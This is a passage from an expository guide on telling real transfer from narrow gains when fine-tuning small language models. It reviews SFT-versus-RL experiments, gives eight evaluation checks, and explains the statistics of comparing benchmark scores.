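A shift can get into an experiment by accident. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) examines a record-matching dataset in which only 0.5% of the non-matching pairs in the training set had the same title, compared with 28.7% in the test set. A model could therefore learn in training that a shared title means a match, and then make mistakes on the test. This shortcut hurt the larger model more. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 85.0, with large differences between runs, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 97.6. After the researchers rebalanced the data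 so that about 6% of non-matching pairs shared a title in every part, both models scored about 98.

### A card game with a changed rule

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT), here training on correct solutions, with reinforcement learning (RL). It used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a card game in which the player must combine four cards by arithmetic to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave these new values.

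With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, for instance, the training rule counts the king as 10, so 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24 is a solution. The new rule counts the king as 13, which raises that sum to 27, and the player has to find another solution, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. A model that has only learned the old rule will keep using 10 for the king.

Both methods started from the same lightly trained model and used the same amount of computation. In an additional navigation task, the model was trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right".

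| Test with the changed rule | Starting point | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, single steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with street images, single steps | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised training made the model worse on every changed rule, and reinforcement learning made it better. The card-game evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the model still failed 85% of the hands. The gain also depended on feedback, and it shrank to about half a point when the model had only one attempt at each hand instead of several, each checked by a program. Without some supervised training first, reinforcement learning failed because the model's answers were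 too disorganised to earn any useful reward.

### Why supervised training failed, and when it doesn't

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reran the card game with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and blamed the training prompts. Every training example had stated the same rule, so the models could learn to answer without reading it. To check, the researchers stated a new rule in the prompt but marked the answers by the old one. Their Llama model scored 0.68 on this test, nearly the same as its 0.71 on ordinary hands, so it was still playing competently by the old rule and ignoring the new one.

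They then varied the rule from one training example to the next, added worked reasoning to the solutions, or did both. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates.

| Training | Face cards all count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Worked reasoning | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 0.93 | 0.89 |
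| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Varying the rules was enough when the new values were familiar numbers, but it didn't help when they were 11, 12 and 13. Chu and colleagues' test had therefore combined two changes, a new rule and numbers that never appeared in the training hands, and worked reasoning handled both.

This result is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it seems, because the worked reasoning came from another model that had been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also reported each model at whichever stage of training gave the best average on these tests, which inflates all the scores. Accuracy still fell sharply on harder problems. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the best supervised Qwen model solved every small grid with one box but only 40% of larger grids with two, compared with 10% for reinforcement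 learning.

Later papers disagree about what counts as a fair comparison. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning and supervised training to the same starting models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, using the same dataset. The models trained by reinforcement learning generalised well, while the supervised ones sometimes lost general abilities. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that using the same problems doesn't give both methods the same amount of training data, because reinforcement learning makes several attempts at each problem and supervised training usually uses one solution.

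Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per problem, raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one solution per problem scored lower. Supervised training matched reinforcement learning when it used the same number of written attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones. It scored higher when 10% of the attempts came from a stronger model and 90% from the model already trained by reinforcement learning. So here too, supervised training caught up partly by copying the output of reinforcement learning.

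The choice of training examples also matters. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that supervised training on images and text overtook reinforcement learning on shifted tests once the researchers removed the hard examples, which have little effect in reinforcement learning. In the tool-selection study, supervised training likewise produced most of the gain that carried over to new tools.

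### Does a larger model carry its gains further?

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested this directly by training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. The largest model improved broadly, even in subjects the training didn't cover, rising from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 2 points on programming and 9 on science. The smallest gained almost nothing or got worse, even on mathematics, and kept writing very long answers. Ren and colleagues think it imitated the style of careful reasoning without learning the method. Size had a similar effect on the models of human choice, especially on new kinds of experiment.

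Testing too early in training can hide transfer. The models often got worse on other subjects before they got better, so a test after one pass through the data would have missed much of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain. But training on long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Training on puzzles can improve a strong enough model's mathematics. Ren and colleagues also trained on Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game, with long worked reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, though the game uses only the four basic operations. InternLM2.5, which has 20 billion parameters but started out much weaker, went from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the gain does not depend on the number of parameters alone. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter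 model only on logic puzzles raised the share of hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts from 16% to 36%.

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of data and tested whether the mixtures that did best before fine-tuning still did best afterwards. The average correlation was 0.59 for the larger model and 0.49 for the smaller one, so scores before fine-tuning predicted scores afterwards slightly better at the larger size. This doesn't show that gains from fine-tuning generalize further in the larger model.

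## How to tell transfer from a narrow gain

The puzzle and graph experiments changed one property of the data at a time. Studies of real work usually change several at once, and some change none. The table shows what each case tested, and its second column lists what the small model mainly lacked before fine-tuning: a format or set of labels, a procedure, or facts.

| Case | What the small model lacked | Training data | Larger model tuned on the same data? | Shift tested | Did the gain survive? |
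|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 tasks, mostly labelling | Labels, format | One task per model | No | Different test set, for programming only | Unclear; GPT-4 kept a large lead |
| Airbnb's content check | Labels | One task, one company | No | None | Not tested |
| Bridgewater's documents | Labels | Six tasks, one firm | The tuned model was itself large | None | Not tested |
| Sorting messages by intent | Procedure | Three intent collections and other exercises | Only up to 4 billion | A bank's messages | Yes, on the same kind of task |
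| Human choices | Procedure | 160 experiments | Yes, 70 billion | 18 new experiments | On similar experiments, yes; on others, often not |
| Tool selection | Procedure | Tools from one marketplace | No | Four other tool collections | Mostly |
| Medical models | Facts, exam format | Articles and exam questions | In some families | Hospital records | Mixed |
| Lang1 | Labels, the language of notes | One hospital group, very many notes | Only with a small adapter | A hospital in Boston | Yes, at a lower score |
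| Database queries | Procedure | Many databases, many wrong answers | Most tuned models were themselves large | Corrected answers, a harder benchmark | Often not |
| Imitating ChatGPT | Facts | Broad conversations | No | Knowledge and programming tests | No, only the style |
| VibeThinker | Procedure | Mostly contest problems | No | New contests, science questions | On contests, yes; on science, little at first |
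| Grid puzzles | Procedure | Over 100 puzzle families | No | Larger grids | Mostly not |
| Graph properties | Procedure | Three kinds of random graph | No | Larger graphs, an unseen kind | Rankings yes, exact values less |
| Product matching | Procedure, labels | One dataset at a time | Yes, GPT-4o-mini | Other shops, academic publications | Between most shops, yes; on publications, no |

Few of these studies tuned a larger model on the same data, so in most cases where a small model won, the larger model had not been tuned for the task. Airbnb and Bridgewater, the cases closest to what a company would do, did not report testing their models on data that differed from the training data.

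### What the surviving gains share

When a gain transferred, the small model had usually learned a procedure and got the facts it needed from the prompt. A tool-selection model gets each tool's description in its prompt, and an intent classifier gets the list of intents. The imitation chatbots needed facts that weren't in their prompts, and they learned few of those facts from ChatGPT's conversations.

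The new data also resembled the old in form. The tool-selection models picked one tool for each step, whichever collection the tools came from. Li and Wagle's classifier handled unseen messages from a bank, but it got worse at yes/no questions, which its training set lacked.

Varied training data seem to help, though the evidence is thin. Nishat and colleagues raised the number of puzzle families in the training set from 60 to 193 and tested on the same 50 families each time. Qwen3's score rose from 39.3% to 51.6%, and T5Gemma's from 7.5% to 13.0%. But the larger sets also held more examples, and every set included the 50 test families. The experiment shows that training on other puzzles improves a model on familiar ones, but it didn't test whether this helps with new ones.

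The grid puzzles and Lang1 don't fit this account. The puzzle models had varied training data, a rule they could read from the prompt, and the same answer format in training and testing, yet most of their gain vanished on larger grids, where the answers are longer. Lang1 learned from one hospital group's labels, which should be especially local knowledge, yet training on them worked about as well in Boston as training on Boston's own labels, perhaps because hospitals everywhere record deaths and readmissions in much the same way.

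The training method also affects transfer. Dai and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods for tool search, and only their own produced a gain that carried over to new apps.

### Prompts and the starting model

A team can find out whether its tuned small model's gain is transfer or a narrow gain by running the eight checks below, roughly in order, because a mistake in an early check distorts the later ones. Before starting, the team should choose which version of the tuned model to test. Nishat and colleagues tested Qwen3 on the original ARC puzzles at many stages of training, and its score varied between 0.25% and 3.5% even while its score on familiar puzzles was rising. Anyone who picks the best stage after seeing the out-of-distribution results will report some luck as transfer.

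The first check is to give every model the best prompt the team can find, with equal effort for each, because a prompt that suits one model can hurt another. Nishat and colleagues varied the number of solved examples in each puzzle. Going from one example to four lowered T5Gemma's score from 43.6% to 23.4% and raised Qwen3's from 36.7% to 51.9%, which reversed their ranking. Most papers mention the number of examples only briefly.

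If the small model's lead disappears once the large model gets clear definitions and worked examples, the tuning taught a format or convention that a prompt can supply. If the lead remains, a better prompt might still remove it. The comparison also covers only the data tested. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt, using 18 open models and artificial languages defined by exact rules. Fine-tuning usually did better when the test language was the training language. The two methods did equally well on other languages, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the training language.

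The second check is to run the exact starting model under the same conditions as the tuned one, including any restriction to a list of valid answers. If that restriction alone closes most of the gap between them, the gain came mostly from learning the answer format. A further control is to tune the same model on unrelated data. Oh and Gobet ran similar controls and confirmed that their gain came from the psychology experiments, not from fine-tuning itself.

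However, comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model is a poor way to assess the training data, because a weak model improves with almost any data. The medical models built on Llama 3.1, for example, improved on hospital records.

### One training set, three starting models

To separate the effect of the training data from that of the starting model, researchers can tune several starting models on the same data. Before 2025, several groups had tuned models to answer questions about tables, but each used its own data and its own starting model, so nobody could tell which of the two was responsible for a good score. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, OLMo and Phi 3) separately on four of those training sets. They tested the twelve tuned models and the three starting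 models on 16 table tasks.

One of the tasks, InfoTabs, asks whether a table supports a statement. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Mistral | OLMo | Phi 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 | 21.4 | 62.3 |
| TableLlama's | 27.7 | 15.0 | 54.3 |
| TableLLM's | 15.4 | 16.9 | 44.6 |
| TableBench's | 27.5 | 6.5 | 65.3 |
| Table-GPT's | 35.8 | 33.0 | 67.0 |

All three models scored 6 to 15 points lower after fine-tuning on TableLlama's data, so the data are probably the cause. Those data include examples from TabFact, another test of checking statements against tables, and the same models gained 21 to 46 points on new TabFact questions. A team that tested only on TabFact would have concluded that its model had learned to check facts. Deng and colleagues suspect that the models learned patterns specific to TabFact instead of a way of reasoning.

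Fine-tuning on Table-GPT's data lowered Mistral's score by 7 points but raised OLMo's by almost 12 and Phi 3's by almost 5, so testing only one model could have given a misleading view of the data. Phi 3 scored highest with every training set, as it had before tuning. Deng and colleagues found that the best model before tuning was typically also the best afterwards, so a team can choose its starting model by testing the candidates untuned.

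Some of the losses may be failures to answer in the expected format. Deng and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it contained the correct label and no other. Mistral tuned on TableLLM's data scored 11.9% on TabFact, where random guessing would score about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The second check, which restricts the model's outputs, would distinguish these failures from a loss of ability.

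### A larger model tuned on the same data

The third check shows whether a small model's parity with a large one holds only on the in-distribution test. The original Table-GPT was a tuned version of GPT-3.5, a stronger general model than any of the three 7-billion-parameter models that Deng and colleagues tuned. On the four tasks in its training data, the best of these small models was well ahead of the tuned GPT-3.5 on one, about level on two and 6 points behind on the fourth. On four tasks outside the training data, the tuned GPT-3.5 led the best small model by 5 to 26 points. Models tuned to predict human choices were also nearly level across sizes on familiar experiments but far apart on new ones. This pattern is a sign that the in-distribution test is too easy to separate the models.

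Larger models don't always transfer better. *GLARE* (2026) describes models tuned to turn plain-language questions about a machine-learning system's explanations into database queries. Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters all scored about 95% on new questions like those in training, but only 30% to 35% on out-of-distribution ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 93.0% and 40.0%. Since the largest Gemma lost accuracy in the same way as one 13 times smaller, the training data or the original pretraining probably matters more here than the number of parameters.

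A larger model may do badly because it had the wrong settings, as may have happened to the 70-billion-parameter model in the Lang1 comparison. A team that lacks the resources to tune a very large model can instead tune several sizes from one family, as Oh and Gobet did, and see whether extra size helps more on new data than on familiar data.

### New groups, new tasks and new problems

The fourth check tests the model on data that differ from the training set, in two stages. The team first holds back whole groups, such as every email from certain customers, every note from one hospital or every question about one database, because a random split puts closely related examples in both the training and the test set. It then holds back a type of task. The insurer could test its email router on emails from the rival's customers, and then on judging how urgent an email is.

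Zhou and colleagues chose their four new tool collections to vary separately how far the tools are from the training set and how many tools a request needs. This design lets readers trace a drop in the score to one of the two. A report should say how its test data differ from the training data, because "out-of-distribution" alone means little.

Fine-tuning typically helps less on new datasets. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) tuned Italian medical models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested them on six datasets they hadn't trained on. They still beat their starting models, but by much less than on familiar datasets, and they trailed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had only four worked examples in its prompt. Only part of the gain transferred, and the transfer ratio from the product-matching experiments measures how much. Since the new data may be harder, the starting model and the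 larger model also need to be tested on it.

The fifth check uses problems written after all of the model's training data was collected, including the fine-tuning examples and any answers from a teacher model. If the tuned model's score drops from old problems to new ones much more than the score of a model that couldn't have seen the old ones, the tuned model was recalling answers.

A team can also measure directly how much of its training set the model has memorised. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, tuned models for one epoch on a million short passages. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it wrote the next 50 exactly. They excluded passages the model could already complete before tuning. A 1.4-billion-parameter model reproduced 0.015% of general web passages but 4.6% of passages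 from a company's emails.

Repeated and templated text accounts for much of the memorisation in emails, which is a concern for an insurer whose customers copy phrases from its forms. Borkar and colleagues fitted trends to models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and by those trends a model ten times larger memorises about 2.5 to 7 times as many passages. Before any tuning, they could predict which passages a model would memorise, and removing the likeliest ones reduced memorisation with almost no loss of general performance.

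A model can benefit from having seen a test problem without reproducing it word for word, so a low rate of exact copying doesn't rule out contamination. A good score on new problems, such as VibeThinker-3B's on recent programming contests, rules out recall, but the model's skill may still be limited to that kind of problem.

### Altered inputs and corrected labels

For the sixth check, the team changes the inputs in ways that have a known effect on the answer. Listing a graph's nodes in a different order should not change the answer, because the graph is the same. Neural networks designed for graphs give the same answer in any order, but Podstawski points out that language models are not guaranteed to. Other changes, such as new numbers in a mathematics problem, should change the answer, and a model that repeats the old answer has memorised it.

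Masking removes part of the input. For example, the insurer could delete the familiar phrases from the 800 test emails that contain them. If the tuned model drops from 98% to about 60%, its level before tuning, it was relying on those phrases. If it stays near 90%, it learned to use the rest of the email as well.

A drop after masking is ambiguous, though, because masking can also confuse a model, as it seems to have done in some of Oh and Gobet's experiments. Running the starting model on the same masked emails gives some idea of the size of that effect.

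The seventh check is to correct the test labels and rescore every model. It is a warning sign if a tuned model's score stays flat or falls while the other models' scores rise, as happened with some text-to-SQL systems. The checkers should work on a random sample without knowing which model gave which answer. If they look only at the questions that the favoured model got wrong, their corrections can only raise its score.

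Correcting labels can't remove the checkers' own habits, so it is better if different people correct the training and test data. A label that looks wrong may follow a company rule. If the insurer sends all emails about hail to the property department, even those about cars, a model that does the same is right for that insurer.

### Abilities the training did not target

The eighth check compares the tuned model with its starting model on tasks it was never tuned for, using more than one general test. In the table study, scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, changed by less than 2 points in all twelve tuned models. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as "return the answer in JSON format", the four tuned Mistral models fell from 58.8% to between 29.6% and 38.0%, while the four tuned Phi 3 models rose from 60.7% to between 63.3% and 70.1%. The same data had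 opposite effects on the two starting models, and MMLU alone would have shown neither.

A model's confidence can change even when its accuracy doesn't. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) therefore compared the tuned model with the starting model on both accuracy and how widely each spread its probability over the answer options, using MMLU's 14,042 questions.

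Larger models may lose less general ability when fine-tuned. *TurtleAI* (2026) tuned Qwen2-VL models to write programs that reproduce a drawing, then tested them on two general programming benchmarks. The 72-billion-parameter version kept more of its general ability, possibly because it has more capacity to retain old knowledge while learning.

A large gain on the target task and losses on most others suggest that training overwrote general abilities to fit one dataset. Steady scores on the other tasks show only that training did no harm on those tests, which isn't evidence of transfer. Losses may not matter for a model that does a single job, such as Airbnb's. Most teams should still test some requests where the right response is "none of these" or "the record doesn't say", because tuned models in two of the earlier cases got worse at giving such responses, and standard benchmarks rarely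 test for them.

### How many questions a comparison needs

All eight checks compare scores, and a small test can't separate models that are close. Suppose a model answers a share p of all possible questions correctly. Its score on n randomly chosen questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If a second model of about the same accuracy takes a different random set of n questions, the variances add up, and the 95% interval for the difference between the scores extends

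1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

to either side. With p = 0.7 and n = 140, that is 1.96 × √(0.42/140), or about 11 points. The JAMA cases in the medical comparison numbered exactly 140, and the two best models there, a medical one and a general one, scored 66.4% and 65.0%. The gap is two cases, far inside the margin.

An interval of 3 points either way requires n = 1.96² × 0.42/0.03², or about 1,800 questions. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

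Even 1,800 questions aren't enough to be fairly sure of detecting a real 3-point difference. If the true gap is exactly 3 points, the measured gap will fall short of the margin about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires replacing the 1.96 in the calculation with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number of questions to about 3,700.

### Testing both models on the same questions

These figures assume that each model answers its own set of questions. If both answer the same set, much of the uncertainty cancels out, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question wherever possible. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, and D the difference between the two scores. The interval then extends

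1.96 × √((d − D²)/n)

to either side, so only the questions on which the models differ add uncertainty.

Suppose a tuned small model gets 101 of 140 questions right and a large one gets 91, a gap of about 7 points. If each model answered a separate set of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 18 points, so the large model might be better. If both answered the same questions, and only the small model got 14 of them right while only the large model got 4 others right, the interval shrinks to between 1 and 13 points. McNemar's test treats those 18 questions as coin tosses. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time.

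Pairing helps less when the models make different mistakes. If the same 10-question lead came from 35 wins and 25 losses, the interval would be as wide as with separate tests.

Paired tests usually need about half as many questions as separate tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. This is half the variance for separate tests. At 70% accuracy, 140 questions give an interval of about 8 points either way, and narrowing it to 3 points takes about 900 questions. Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For the 164 problems of HumanEval, with models at about 50% accuracy, Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 points to be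 significant with separate tests, 8 with paired tests, and 2 to 4 with paired tests averaged over repeated attempts.

Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Miller found that accounting for this made the margin of error three times as wide. The problem is worst in out-of-distribution tests. Oh and Gobet's eighteen new experiments contain many choices, but a claim about new kinds of experiment rests on a sample of eighteen. For Lang1, a claim about performance at other hospitals rests on a sample of one hospital.

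A team that runs all eight checks on several models also makes dozens of comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance, even with 14,042 questions. A paired test might have confirmed more of the gaps, but Chandrahas couldn't run one because the models' individual answers weren't public.

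When another model grades the answers, it adds its own error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual calculation, which ignores the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions, gave standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the true margins of error were two to three times as wide as the reported ones. Using several graders and several wordings reduces this error. Adding questions doesn't fix it, because every question goes through the same grader.
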